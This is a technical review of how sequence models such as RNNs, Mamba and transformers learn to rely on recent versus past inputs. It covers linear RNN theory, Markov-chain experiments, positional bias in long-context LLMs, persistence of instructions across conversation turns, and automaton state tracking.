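| 5 | 0.38 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 2.9 |
| 100 | about 10⁻²⁸ | 0.003 |

When ν_W is 0.5, the network learns to use an input 10 steps back about 93 times more slowly than the newest one, and an input 20 steps back about 50,000 times more slowly. Beyond the first few lags, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the lag. When ν_W is 0.9, ρⱼ rises at first, because there are more places in the recurrent weights where a change is useful, and falls only after lag 8. So a network can have a limited memory without favoring the current input.

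In the test with the lamp and the key, suppose a linear network has to report whether the agent collected the key exactly 10 steps ago, and a lamp that flashes now gives the same answer in every training example. The error then has the same gradient with respect to both signals' coefficients, and training changes them in the ratio of ρ₀ to ρ₁₀. About 99 percent of the change goes to the lamp's coefficient when ν_W = 0.5, but about 70 percent goes to the key's when ν_W = 0.9. The theorem therefore supports the current-cue claim for some starting weights and contradicts it for others.

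Emami and colleagues tested the theory with ν_W = 0.3. They trained recurrent networks of 1,000 hidden units to reproduce an input after a delay. The networks' error on new sequences rose with the delay, while that of an ordinary convolution hardly changed. The researchers also predicted a macaque's reaching movements from the activity of 52 neurons. With 4.5 minutes of data, the recurrent network explained more of the variation than the convolution (60 against 59 percent in one direction, and 43 against 39 in the other). With all 51 minutes, the convolution was slightly better. A bias toward short memory can help when data are scarce, because it leaves the network fewer ways to fit noise.

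The theorem applies only to linear networks with infinitely many hidden units, independent random starting weights and a small learning rate. In that limit, each weight barely moves during training, so the network keeps the learning speeds it started with. Smaller networks can change more during training. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that start with small recurrent weights and must add up a noisy input. In these networks, gradient descent creates the slow activity the task needs by enlarging a single eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix.

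### When short memory is what the task needs

*On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the target is always a fixed multiple of the latest input. If the state is the current input, the intended rule is state-based. The researchers trained recurrent networks on short sequences and tested whether they still ignored old inputs on longer ones.

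The training data alone don't guarantee this. If a linear network has at least as many hidden units as the training sequences have steps, some settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly but fail on longer sequences. In one example, the units form a ring, each input moves one place around it per step, and the output reads only the first unit. With 30 units, an input affects the output when it arrives and again 30 steps later, but not in between. Training sequences of five steps are too short to show the second effect.

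Gradient descent did not find solutions that fit the short training sequences but failed on longer ones. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues trained linear networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 30 hidden units on five-step sequences, and all of them remained accurate on sequences of up to 15 steps. To confirm that such solutions existed, they trained other networks with deliberately wrong targets at later steps. Those networks fit the first five steps and failed afterwards.

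They also proved a theorem for linear networks that start with a symmetric recurrent matrix and identical input and output weights. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry, so the response at lag j always has the form

Σᵢ uᵢ² λᵢʲ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix and uᵢ measures how strongly direction i connects to the input and output. If training brings the loss to zero, the response at lag 2 is zero. Every term in that sum is a square, so every term must be zero, and the response then vanishes at all longer lags too. A very small loss is not enough. A direction with λ = 2 and a tiny u hardly affects short sequences, but its contribution doubles with every extra step.

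In both this study and Emami and colleagues' delay task, gradient descent tended to produce networks that responded weakly to distant inputs. This helps when the target doesn't depend on those inputs, because the network doesn't learn spurious long-range effects that the short training sequences didn't rule out. But when the target does depend on a distant input, the network's response to it develops slowly and may still be too weak when training stops.

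Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also generated targets using a network with a three-dimensional memory. Networks trained on five-step sequences of these data were again accurate on longer sequences, so forgetting alone does not explain the successful extrapolation.

### When the current input already resembles the past

Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, tracked small linear networks during training. Under their assumptions, a network splits into independent parts that each behave like the one-unit network above. When the task was to add up all the inputs, training brought the recurrent weights to the ideal value of 1, and networks trained on sequences of four inputs could add up 100. When the last input strongly predicted the target and earlier inputs mattered less, w fell to roughly 0 and the network discarded its memory. Proca and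 colleagues say their results suggest "a recency bias", but that the combined importance of earlier inputs can outweigh it.

Their theory assumes that inputs at different times are unrelated. Real observations usually resemble the ones just before them, so the present already contains some information about the past. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the theory to this case. A one-unit network that starts with small weights develops a positive w only if

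s₁ / s₀ > r,

where s₀ and s₁ are the target's correlations with the newest input and the one before it, and r is the correlation between those two inputs. The network builds up memory only if the previous input matters more than its resemblance to the newest input can explain.

In one of their tasks, an input's correlation with the target falls by a factor of 0.6 for each step back. The correlation between successive inputs determined what the network learned:

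| Correlation r between successive inputs | Final w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 |

With r = 0.6, w rose early in training and then returned to zero. With r = 0.9 it became negative, so the network compared each input with the past and responded to changes. Fokam and colleagues also tested the threshold on 19 real data series, including weather, financial and brain recordings, and the networks switched where the formula predicted.

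Dropping the memory is optimal at r = 0.6, where the rule that uses only the newest input achieves the lowest possible error on the training data. That rule would become a shortcut if the inputs later became less correlated. The other results depend partly on the network having only one unit. When Fokam and colleagues added a second unit and used correlations between 0.7 and 0.9, one unit settled at w = 0.6 and the other at w = 0 in all 100 training runs. The unit at 0 passed on the newest input, so the other could retain information about earlier inputs.

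### Learning to wait before responding

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 nonlinear recurrent networks on tasks modelled on animal experiments. Each network received one of two cues for 30 milliseconds of simulated time, had to produce no output during a delay, and then had to report the cue for 50 milliseconds. The largest learning rate at which training still worked fell roughly in proportion to the delay to the power −2.4, so doubling the delay cut it to about a fifth. If the network also had to stop its output after responding, the power was about −1.6, and doubling the delay cut the largest workable rate to about a third. Smaller learning rates make training slower, so long delays eventually become impractical.

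Networks had little trouble with a version that did not require a delayed output, and trial length made almost no difference, so long sequences alone were not the problem. But the original task requires the network both to remember the cue and to hold back its response until the right moment. The researchers' mathematical models include only the second requirement, and one of them predicts a power between −2 and −3. A rule such as "reward the treasure if the agent has the key" doesn't require a delayed response, so it may be easier to learn over the same interval. The task also measures how hard a history-dependent rule is to learn, not whether networks prefer a shortcut, because the current input never reveals the answer.

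The networks solved the task in two ways. In some, activity moved slowly during the delay and then settled. In others, it followed a loop, so the network would repeat its response after the trial ended. Both solutions fit the data when training did not cover the period after the trial. Longer delays made loops more common.

A stronger dependence on the past doesn't always make a task harder. In *The impact of memory on learning sequence-to-sequence tasks*, Seif, Loos and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer from a particle's motion which of two positions its trap occupied. The networks made fewer errors when the trap's switches were memoryless or very regular than when they were slightly regular. Giving non-recurrent networks more past inputs reduced errors, but enlarging a GRU's hidden state hardly helped.

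### Gates, starting weights and state-space models

Gated networks can keep the factor at each step close to 1 for as long as they need a piece of information. An LSTM has a memory cell that it updates roughly as

cellₜ = fₜ × cellₜ₋₁ + new information,

where the forget gate fₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. If f stays at 0.99, 37 percent of the old content remains after 100 steps. If it stays at 0.9, only 0.003 percent does. The network can also lower f when it no longer needs the content. Kurtkaya and colleagues note that this flexibility has costs: long timescales can slow down decisions, and the extra weights make training more complicated.

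Long memory also makes a network sensitive to small changes in its weights, even if its gradients don't vanish. Under a constant input x, the one-unit network's hidden state settles at h = ux/(1 − w). This is 100ux when w is 0.99 and 1,000ux when w is 0.999, so raising w by less than 1 percent multiplies the hidden state by ten.

State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear update for the hidden state:

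hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ bₜ(xₜ).

The matrix A is usually diagonal, so each number in the hidden state has its own retention factor. In many of these models, the starting weights come from a theory called HiPPO, which gives a matrix that lets the hidden state store a compressed approximation of the whole input so far. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) names this initialisation as one reason why Mamba, a widely used state-space model, can match transformers of similar size on standard language tests. But *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that Mamba and its predecessor S4 omit a factor of 1/t from the original theory. Without this factor, the approximation gives exponentially more weight to recent inputs.

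Mamba's other main addition is selection, which computes Δₜ from the current input and sets the retention factor to exp(ΔₜA), where A is negative. If A is −1, a Δₜ of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old content, while a Δₜ of 3 keeps only 5 percent, so the new input mostly replaces the old content.

### Recency in state-space models

Selective state-space models such as Mamba still have a recency bias. Wang and colleagues prove that if every retention factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, an input's influence on a layer's output falls at least exponentially with distance. The fall can be slow if the largest factor is close to 1, so the theorem alone doesn't show that practical models forget too soon. They therefore measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes and found an exponential decline before and during training. Since the decline was present before the models had seen any data,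 the data can't be its only cause.

They then trained models to classify small images from a sequence of 1,024 pixels and added noise to 32 pixels at the start or the end.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise on first 32 pixels | Noise on last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67% | 66% | 13% |
| RWKV (a related recurrent model) | 47% | 47% | 15% |
| Transformer | 58% | 45% | 54% |

Mamba could hardly have reached 67 percent from the last 32 pixels alone. More likely, it used the earlier pixels too, and late noise obscured what it had stored. In another test, similar to a cue-conflict test, the researchers replaced a quarter or about half of an image's pixels with pixels from a picture of a horse. State-space models answered "horse" much more often when the replaced pixels were at the end of the sequence than at the beginning. The transformer answered "horse" about equally often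 in both cases.

Some of this recency is useful. Wang and colleagues note that the next word in ordinary text depends mostly on recent words, and that decaying influence helps models handle sequences longer than those in training. The recency is also avoidable. They fixed one retention factor at 1, so part of the hidden state never decays, and another at 0, so another part always reflects the current input. This raised a four-layer Mamba's accuracy from 34 to 82 percent on a task that required recalling one of 256 stored pairs.

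Mamba can also lose information because it fails to store it properly. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave Mamba-2 models a name followed by a long phone book and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models needed to store only one entry, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" next to the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. Copying the Δ values for the number's ten digits from a run with this label into a run without it raised accuracy to nearly the same level.

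Without the label, it took about ten layers for the model's internal representation of an entry to clearly mark it as the right one, and several more for Δ to reflect this. By then, many of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already processed it. For history-dependent rules, this suggests that an event is easier to remember if it is obviously important when it happens. A network with enough memory to store an event may still lose it if its importance depends on something much earlier.

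## Do transformers learn memoryless predictions before history-dependent ones?

A transformer can attend directly to early events, but it could still learn to use the present before it learns to use the past. Researchers have studied the order of learning with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. Because the experimenters set these probabilities, they can calculate the lowest possible loss and compare the network with simpler strategies throughout training. Transformers trained on such sequences usually begin by learning how common each symbol is. Predictions based only on these frequencies ignore the present symbol, so they aren't evidence of a bias toward the present state.

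### Ignoring both past and present

*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) uses chains of zeros and ones. After a 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability p, and after a 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability q. In the long run, the share of ones is p/(p + q). Older symbols add no information, so the best rule is state-based if the state is the current symbol.

Take p = q = 0.8, so that the sequence mostly alternates. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a model that has learned only the overall frequencies gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per symbol. A model that uses the current symbol gives a switch a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is

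0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with tied weights, a common design in which the same numbers encode each symbol at the input and score it at the output. They proved that when p + q > 1, this network has a local minimum at the frequency solution, where it gives the same prediction whatever its input. No small change to the weights lowers the loss there, so gradient descent stops even though a better solution exists.

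When p + q is below 1, the same network usually finds the best solution. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, it learned the correct probabilities using only the latest of up to 1,024 available symbols, and attention contributed about 1 percent of the signal.

| | p = q = 0.2 (mostly repeats) | p = q = 0.8 (mostly alternates) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss using overall frequencies | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss using the current symbol | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
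| Where small starting weights lead | current symbol | overall frequencies |

The two chains are equally predictable, and the best rule for each needs only the current symbol, so neither the memory required nor the possible gain in accuracy explains why the network learns only one of them.

In a follow-up, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, traced the difference to the starting weights. They reduced the network to two numbers, e for the tied weights and w for the layer after attention. The log-odds that the next symbol is 1 are then

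e²(1 + 2w|w|) xₙ + c,

where xₙ is the current symbol and c is a constant that training also adjusts. The best solution needs the factor in front of xₙ to equal ln[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)]. This is 2.77 when p = q = 0.2 and −2.77 when p = q = 0.8.

Training normally starts with e and w close to zero, where the factor is roughly e² and so can't be negative. A positive factor makes the model predict repetition. In the repeating chain, a larger e lowers the loss, and training reaches the best solution. In the alternating chain, any e other than zero makes the predictions worse, so gradient descent shrinks it until only the constant is left. The model can predict alternation only if w is below about −0.71. For example, w = −1 and e² = 2.77 give the right probabilities.

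The researchers confirmed this in the full one-layer network with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Starting from ordinary small random weights, the network reached the frequency solution, with a loss of about 0.96 bits. When they chose the starting weights using the theory, it reached the best solution, with a loss of about 0.89 bits.

The trap also depends on the architecture. In *Attention with Markov*, networks with separate input and output weights escaped it, as did networks with two or more layers. The deeper networks' loss first levelled off at the value for predicting overall symbol frequencies and only later fell to the minimum, so they learned a constant prediction before a rule based on the present symbol.

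### When the relevant symbol is one step back

Makkuva and colleagues also interleaved two independent chains, one in the odd positions and one in the even, so that the next symbol depends on the previous symbol and not on the current one. The best prediction rule is then history-dependent, although it still uses only one symbol.

Transformers failed to learn this chain regardless of depth, even when p + q was below 1, and instead predicted the overall frequencies of the symbols. The current symbol carries no information about the next one here, so the failure doesn't show a preference for relying on it.

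Restricting attention to recent symbols solved the problem. A one-layer network learned the correct rule when it could attend to up to about 50 symbols, but not when it could attend to 100. Deeper networks needed narrower windows. The relevant symbol was always inside the window, even when the network failed. Wide windows may fail because attention starts out spread almost evenly, so a single symbol in a window of 100 makes up only about 1 percent of the mixture and has little effect on the loss.

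Later experiments suggest that small transformers can use several past symbols if training lasts long enough. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, used a new random chain for every sequence, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Two-layer networks with one attention head per layer learned chains that depended on the last four symbols, and three-layer networks learned chains that depended on the last eight, the most the researchers tried. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough to represent the right predictor for any number of past symbols. Neither result shows that the networks trained on the interleaved chain would have learned it with longer training.

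Tokenisation can also help transformers move beyond memoryless predictions. Language models usually receive chunks of text, called tokens, instead of single characters. In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024) trained transformers on the interleaved chain with p = q = 0.8. On raw symbols, the networks did no better than predicting from overall symbol frequencies. The researchers then created a dictionary of 10 tokens using byte-pair encoding, a standard method that merges common pairs. With these tokens, networks with as little as one-seventieth of the weights came close to the lowest possible loss.

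The tokenised networks still mostly ignored their context, predicting nearly the same next-token distribution at almost every point in a sequence. This works because a token contains several symbols, and its overall frequency reflects how those symbols depend on each other.

Suppose every string of r symbols is a token, and a model predicts tokens by frequency alone. The first two symbols of each token depend on symbols in the previous token, which the model ignores, so its loss on each of them is 1 bit. Its loss on each of the other r − 2 symbols is 0.72 bits. The average loss is 0.86 bits per symbol for four-symbol tokens and 0.78 for ten-symbol tokens. Ten-symbol tokens need a dictionary of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, but the researchers prove that dictionaries learned from data can reach the same loss with far fewer entries.

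The complete system follows a history-dependent rule if each symbol counts as one observation, but it is close to memoryless if each token does.

### From single symbols to pairs

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) followed the order of learning more closely. It also used a new random chain for each training sequence, usually with two or three symbols, and compared a two-layer transformer's predictions with three strategies. The first gives every symbol the same probability. The second predicts from how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence so far. The third predicts from what has followed earlier appearances of the current symbol.

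For example, suppose the sequence so far is A B A B B A B A. Each letter has appeared four times, so the counting strategy gives B a probability of 0.5. The current symbol is A, and each of the three earlier A's was followed by B. With two symbols, the estimate based on pairs is

(times B followed A + 1) / (times anything followed A + 2) = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from reaching certainty after a few examples.

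The transformer started by giving every symbol equal probability and quickly moved to counting single symbols. Its loss then hardly changed for a long time, until it dropped suddenly as the network switched to counting pairs. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol at every position, which labelled each symbol with the one before it. The second layer attended to the symbols whose label matched the current symbol. Together, the two layers formed what researchers call an induction head. A transformer with only one layer never switched to counting pairs.

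Edelman and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the two layers' dependence on each other. In a simplified version of the network, the first layer gets a useful training signal only after the second has moved toward its final form. The counting strategy also seems to slow learning. When the researchers trained transformers on chains in which single-symbol counts carried no information, the transformers learned pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. A simple strategy that works moderately well can therefore delay learning a better one, as one would expect from a bias toward simple functions.

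The same pattern held when the next symbol depended on the last two. A transformer with three attention heads per layer first gave every symbol equal probability, then based its predictions on single symbols, then pairs and finally triples.

### Low-order statistics come first

The counting strategy uses every symbol in the sequence, so this order of learning isn't "memoryless first, history later". A memoryless rule, such as "predict the opposite of the current symbol", uses only the current symbol. The counting strategy gives that symbol no special role, and shuffling the past symbols wouldn't change its prediction. It also needs an unbounded count, which no finite-state machine can keep.

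The early strategies all use low-order statistics, which involve few symbols at a time. Overall frequencies involve one symbol, pairs two, and triples three. Rende and colleagues found the same learning order in transformers trained on ordinary text.

The experiments don't show whether a network would favor a present cue over an equally informative past one. In Edelman and colleagues' task, the current symbol is useless without the rest of the sequence, since what follows it differs from chain to chain. In the interleaved chain, it doesn't help at all. The network moves from pairs to triples, so it does start using the current symbol earlier than the preceding one. But pairs are also simpler than triples, so this order could reflect the number of symbols rather than their age. Separating these explanations would require a cue-conflict test, in which the current symbol and an older one point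 to different predictions.

For the treasure task with the lamp and the key, the results suggest that a transformer would first learn the average reward at the treasure and only later learn to adjust it for the lamp or the key. Each adjustment adds one cue, so the order of the statistics alone doesn't favour either.

### Position effects in large language models

Large language models learn from text in which recent words are usually the most informative, so they could favour recent text for reasons unrelated to simplicity. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect combines a preference for early text (primacy) with one for late text (recency).

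*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reproduced the effect by training models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items were best at the most recent ones. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once were most accurate at both ends of the list. A larger Llama model also started from both ends but recalled almost everything. In these experiments, the preference for recent items came from what the training task required.

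The architecture also contributes. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) proves that a transformer favours the beginning and end of its input before any training. Primacy arises because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, and recency arises because some connections pass each position's own information straight to the next layer. Training can strengthen or weaken these tendencies. Salvatore and colleagues found no primacy in a model whose encoder reads the list in both directions.

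Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each of ten words influenced the prediction of the next one in four older open models. The influence of the latest words grew from layer to layer, and in the final layer the last word had nearly all of it. Part of this is unavoidable because a transformer's prediction is computed from the last position, so useful information from earlier words has to reach that position by the final layer. In the early layers, which are more informative, the last two words had about 30 to 40 percent of the influence, compared with 20 percent if all ten had counted equally. The pattern was almost identical for scrambled text, so it wasn't a response to the meaning of the words.

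How much position matters now depends on input length and the task. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) finds that the dip in accuracy for text in the middle is clearest when the input fills up to half of the model's window. In longer inputs, the advantage of early text fades while that of late text remains. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens and found no dip in the middle. Moving the relevant items from the start to the end raised accuracy by only 0.022, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, still shows a dip for questions about words and paragraphs. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle,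 apparently because they relied on overlapping words nearby.

Simple retrieval tests have become too easy to reveal much, as Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. They also describe Kimi K3, a model with a one-million-token window. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep a fixed-size recurrent memory with forget gates, much like the recurrent networks that tend to favour recent inputs. The developers published benchmark scores for the full window but did not report how recall varies with position.

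### Do early rules keep their force?

A standing instruction creates a history-dependent rule. If a user starts a conversation by asking for exactly three bullet points in every answer, the right reply to a later question depends on that request. The later question may also suggest a different format, for instance by asking for a detailed comparison.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on conversations of this kind. They counted an answer as correct only if it both dealt with the new question and followed the old rule. On average, 90.9 percent of answers were correct at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12, a difference of one or two answers, since the 875 answers were spread over five conversation lengths. The models differed widely. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct only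 62.4 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell 10 points between turns 3 and 12.

Zhu and Yuan tested whether the models had lost the rule by copying each conversation and asking the model in the copy to restate the rule. The model could do this in 88.6 percent of the failures they identified. This is evidence against the short-memory claim for these models, since the information was still available. It fits the current-cue claim better, because the newest request sometimes had more influence than a rule the model could still repeat. But the models followed the earlier rule in most cases, and some of the failures may have occurred because some models find exact formats difficult.

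Other tests show more decline, though not always because the rule is old. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which uses 50-turn conversations, only two models stayed above 70 percent accuracy throughout, and even their accuracy dropped by 9 and 13 percent between the first and last turns. The active rules were never more than 15 turns old, so the decline seems to come from the length of the conversation and not just the distance to the rule. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal activity, also finds that the effect of an instruction given once weakens over ten turns. Training the method on requests preceded by earlier conversation turns reduced this weakening.

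McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, examined separately how compliance with a rule varies with the rule's position and with the amount of work done since the agent read it. In 1,650 sessions, the coding agent Claude Code read a file of instructions, one of which was to begin every function with a particular comment. Moving this instruction between the top and bottom of a 250-line file had no detectable effect on compliance, but the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 percent with each function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance that started at 95 percent would fall to about 91 percent after ten more functions. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions. McMillan had not planned to test for this decline and found it during the analysis.

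Low scores don't necessarily indicate forgetting. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many simultaneous requirements, the best of 14 models met every automatically checkable requirement in only 48.4 percent of tasks. Many failures involved precise control over the form of an answer, which was difficult even before the benchmark combined several requirements. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come last in Zhu and Yuan's test, so a model's ranking on one such test is weak evidence of how well it retains rules in general.

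Early text can also have too much influence. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises work by Laban and colleagues, who report that when users reveal a task bit by bit, models often answer too soon and then stick to that answer. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the performance gap between tasks given in pieces and tasks given all at once. The study trained five open models to answer as they would have if given the whole task at once. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) examines a related failure, in which an instruction still affects a model's answers after the user withdraws it.

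## When a network does track history, does it learn the intended rule?

A network that tracks history often learns a procedure that matches the intended rule only on sequences like those in its training data. This procedure uses the whole history rather than a state-based shortcut, but it can still fail on longer sequences or sequences where some event is unusually common.

### Three state-tracking tasks

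State tracking means following a finite automaton through a sequence. The automaton starts in a machine state q₀, and each input σₜ moves it to the next one:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

The network receives the inputs and has to report the machine state. This is a reward machine without the rewards. Three tasks come up repeatedly in this research:

- **A switch.** The inputs are "left", "right" and "wait", and the machine state is the latest setting. After left, wait, right, wait, the switch is on the right. Only the latest input other than "wait" matters.
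- **Parity.** The machine state records whether the number of ones so far is odd. Every input matters, but their order doesn't.
- **Swapped objects.** Five balls lie in five boxes, and each input swaps the contents of two boxes. There are 5! = 120 possible arrangements, and the order of the swaps matters. If a ball starts in box 1, swapping boxes 1 and 2 and then boxes 2 and 3 moves it to box 3. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in box 2.

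With random inputs, the newest bit alone doesn't help predict parity, and the newest swap alone barely helps predict the arrangement. A network that does well on these two tasks must therefore use the history. But the tasks can't show whether networks favor state-based rules, because no state-based rule fits the training data.

### A few layers instead of many updates

A recurrent network can simulate an automaton by updating its hidden state once per input, but a transformer usually has too few layers to do the same. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shallow transformer can still compute the automaton's states correctly.

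Their general method combines updates before applying them. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the boxes, and so do two rearrangements in a row. A transformer can combine neighbouring pairs along the whole sequence at once, then combine the results, and so on. Each round doubles the number of inputs that each result covers, so 100 inputs take seven rounds (2⁷ = 128).

Some tasks take even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the 1s and the rest of the layer can work out whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough, at any sequence length, for every automaton that breaks down into switches and counters. The automaton that tracks five objects as they are swapped doesn't break down this way, and no fixed number of layers can simulate it at every length unless a widely believed conjecture in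 complexity theory is false.

The researchers tested whether gradient descent finds such solutions by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. On new sequences of the same kind, accuracy exceeded 99 percent for every automaton, including rearrangements of five objects. But these figures are for the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable.

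Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they need fewer successive steps than the automaton. Such a solution can be correct on every sequence, but it becomes a shortcut in the usual sense if the network has learned only part of it.

This can happen with parity, where a network that counts the ones also has to learn which totals are odd. In 100 random bits, the total lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8 percent of the time, while a total of 80 occurs about once in 2.4 billion sequences. The networks trained on at most a million sequences. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, the transformers became less accurate and did badly on totals that were rare in training. They also became much less accurate on longer sequences. LSTMs kept perfect accuracy in both tests. LSTMs also learned to track rearrangements of five objects when the training data included the machine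 state at only a few steps, while transformers often failed.

The transformers' errors suggest that they counted the ones, which requires the entire history and not just the present input. Counting also keeps more information than the rule needs, since the total has 101 possible values and the automaton has only two machine states. If the transformers did count, this is evidence against the few-states claim and doesn't support the current-cue claim.

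### Why parity is hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the fact that every bit matters. For a function f that outputs −1 or 1, the sensitivity at a string x is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. The average sensitivity for strings of length n is

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of positions i where flipping bit i of x changes f(x)).

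| Function of 100 bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity | 100 |
| Majority (are more than half of the bits ones?) | about 8 |
| The first bit | 1 |

If attention spreads evenly over n inputs, flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n, so the network has to amplify that difference to change its answer. It can do so with large weights or through layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's activity and can greatly enlarge small differences. But this amplification also makes the network sensitive to small changes in its weights.

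Hahn and Rofin prove this for transformers that are wide enough relative to their depth. On long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights shifts the output by a mean squared amount of at least about asₙ/n. For parity this bound is 1, the same error as a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two correct outputs. For majority and the first bit, the bound shrinks to zero as inputs get longer. The weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore lie at isolated points surrounded by much higher loss, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find.

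*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute parity once inputs are long enough. The theorem also covers the parity of any fixed number of bits, including just one. Yet transformers reliably learn to report the first bit at moderate lengths, so a function can be very rare among random networks and still be learnable.

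Sensitivity does not depend on how old an input is. A rule that outputs the oldest bit and a rule that outputs the newest both have a sensitivity of 1. A bias toward low sensitivity works against rules that combine many events, but not against a rule that depends on one past event.

### One procedure for all lengths, or one for each?

If a network has learned the automaton's update rule, training on sequences of one length should help it with other lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this with more than 200,000 training runs. One of their tasks was adding numbers modulo m, which is parity when m = 2. For each kind of network, they searched for N*, the smallest number of training examples with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. They then compared the cost of training separate networks for each length with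 the cost of training one network on all lengths together:

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*(all lengths together).

A κ well above 1 means examples of one length help with the others, and a κ near 1 means the network learns each length separately. For addition modulo 5, transformers that wrote out the running totals had a κ of 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate transformers for each length combined. Recurrent networks had a κ well above 1, except when they had to write out the running totals after reading the whole input. Mamba's κ was closer to that of the transformers. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five objects.

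The format of the training data also mattered a great deal. For parity with sequences of 2 to 20 bits, the smallest successful training sets were:

| What the training data show | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | not learned | 64 |
| Running answers, written after the whole input | 744 | about 13,400 |
| The running answer at each input | about 2,000 | 2 |

Two sequences were enough for the LSTM in the best case because every step came with its own answer. It did badly when it had to write the running answers after the whole input, probably because its fixed-size memory then had to hold all the inputs at once.

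Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences twice as long as any in training. The transformers scored at or near chance in every format. LSTMs trained with an answer at each input scored perfectly or almost perfectly in most settings, including parity at every length tested.

### Which rules carry over to longer sequences?

For some automata, transformers can handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to predict which ones. A C-RASP program can check, for example, whether a string has contained more a's than b's so far. The researchers found a method for deciding whether any given automaton has a C-RASP program. They then trained transformers on 125 automata with strings of up to 50 symbols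 and tested them on strings of up to 500.

Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths when a C-RASP program existed, but usually collapsed soon after length 50 when none did. These are the best results from an extensive search over network sizes, training settings and random starting points, so they show what transformers can learn rather than what they usually learn.

Neither parity nor the switch has a C-RASP program, although the switch has only two settings to remember. Matching brackets nested up to a fixed depth has one, even though it needs more machine states as the depth grows. The number of machine states is therefore a poor guide to which rules transformers extend to longer sequences, which is further evidence against the few-states claim.

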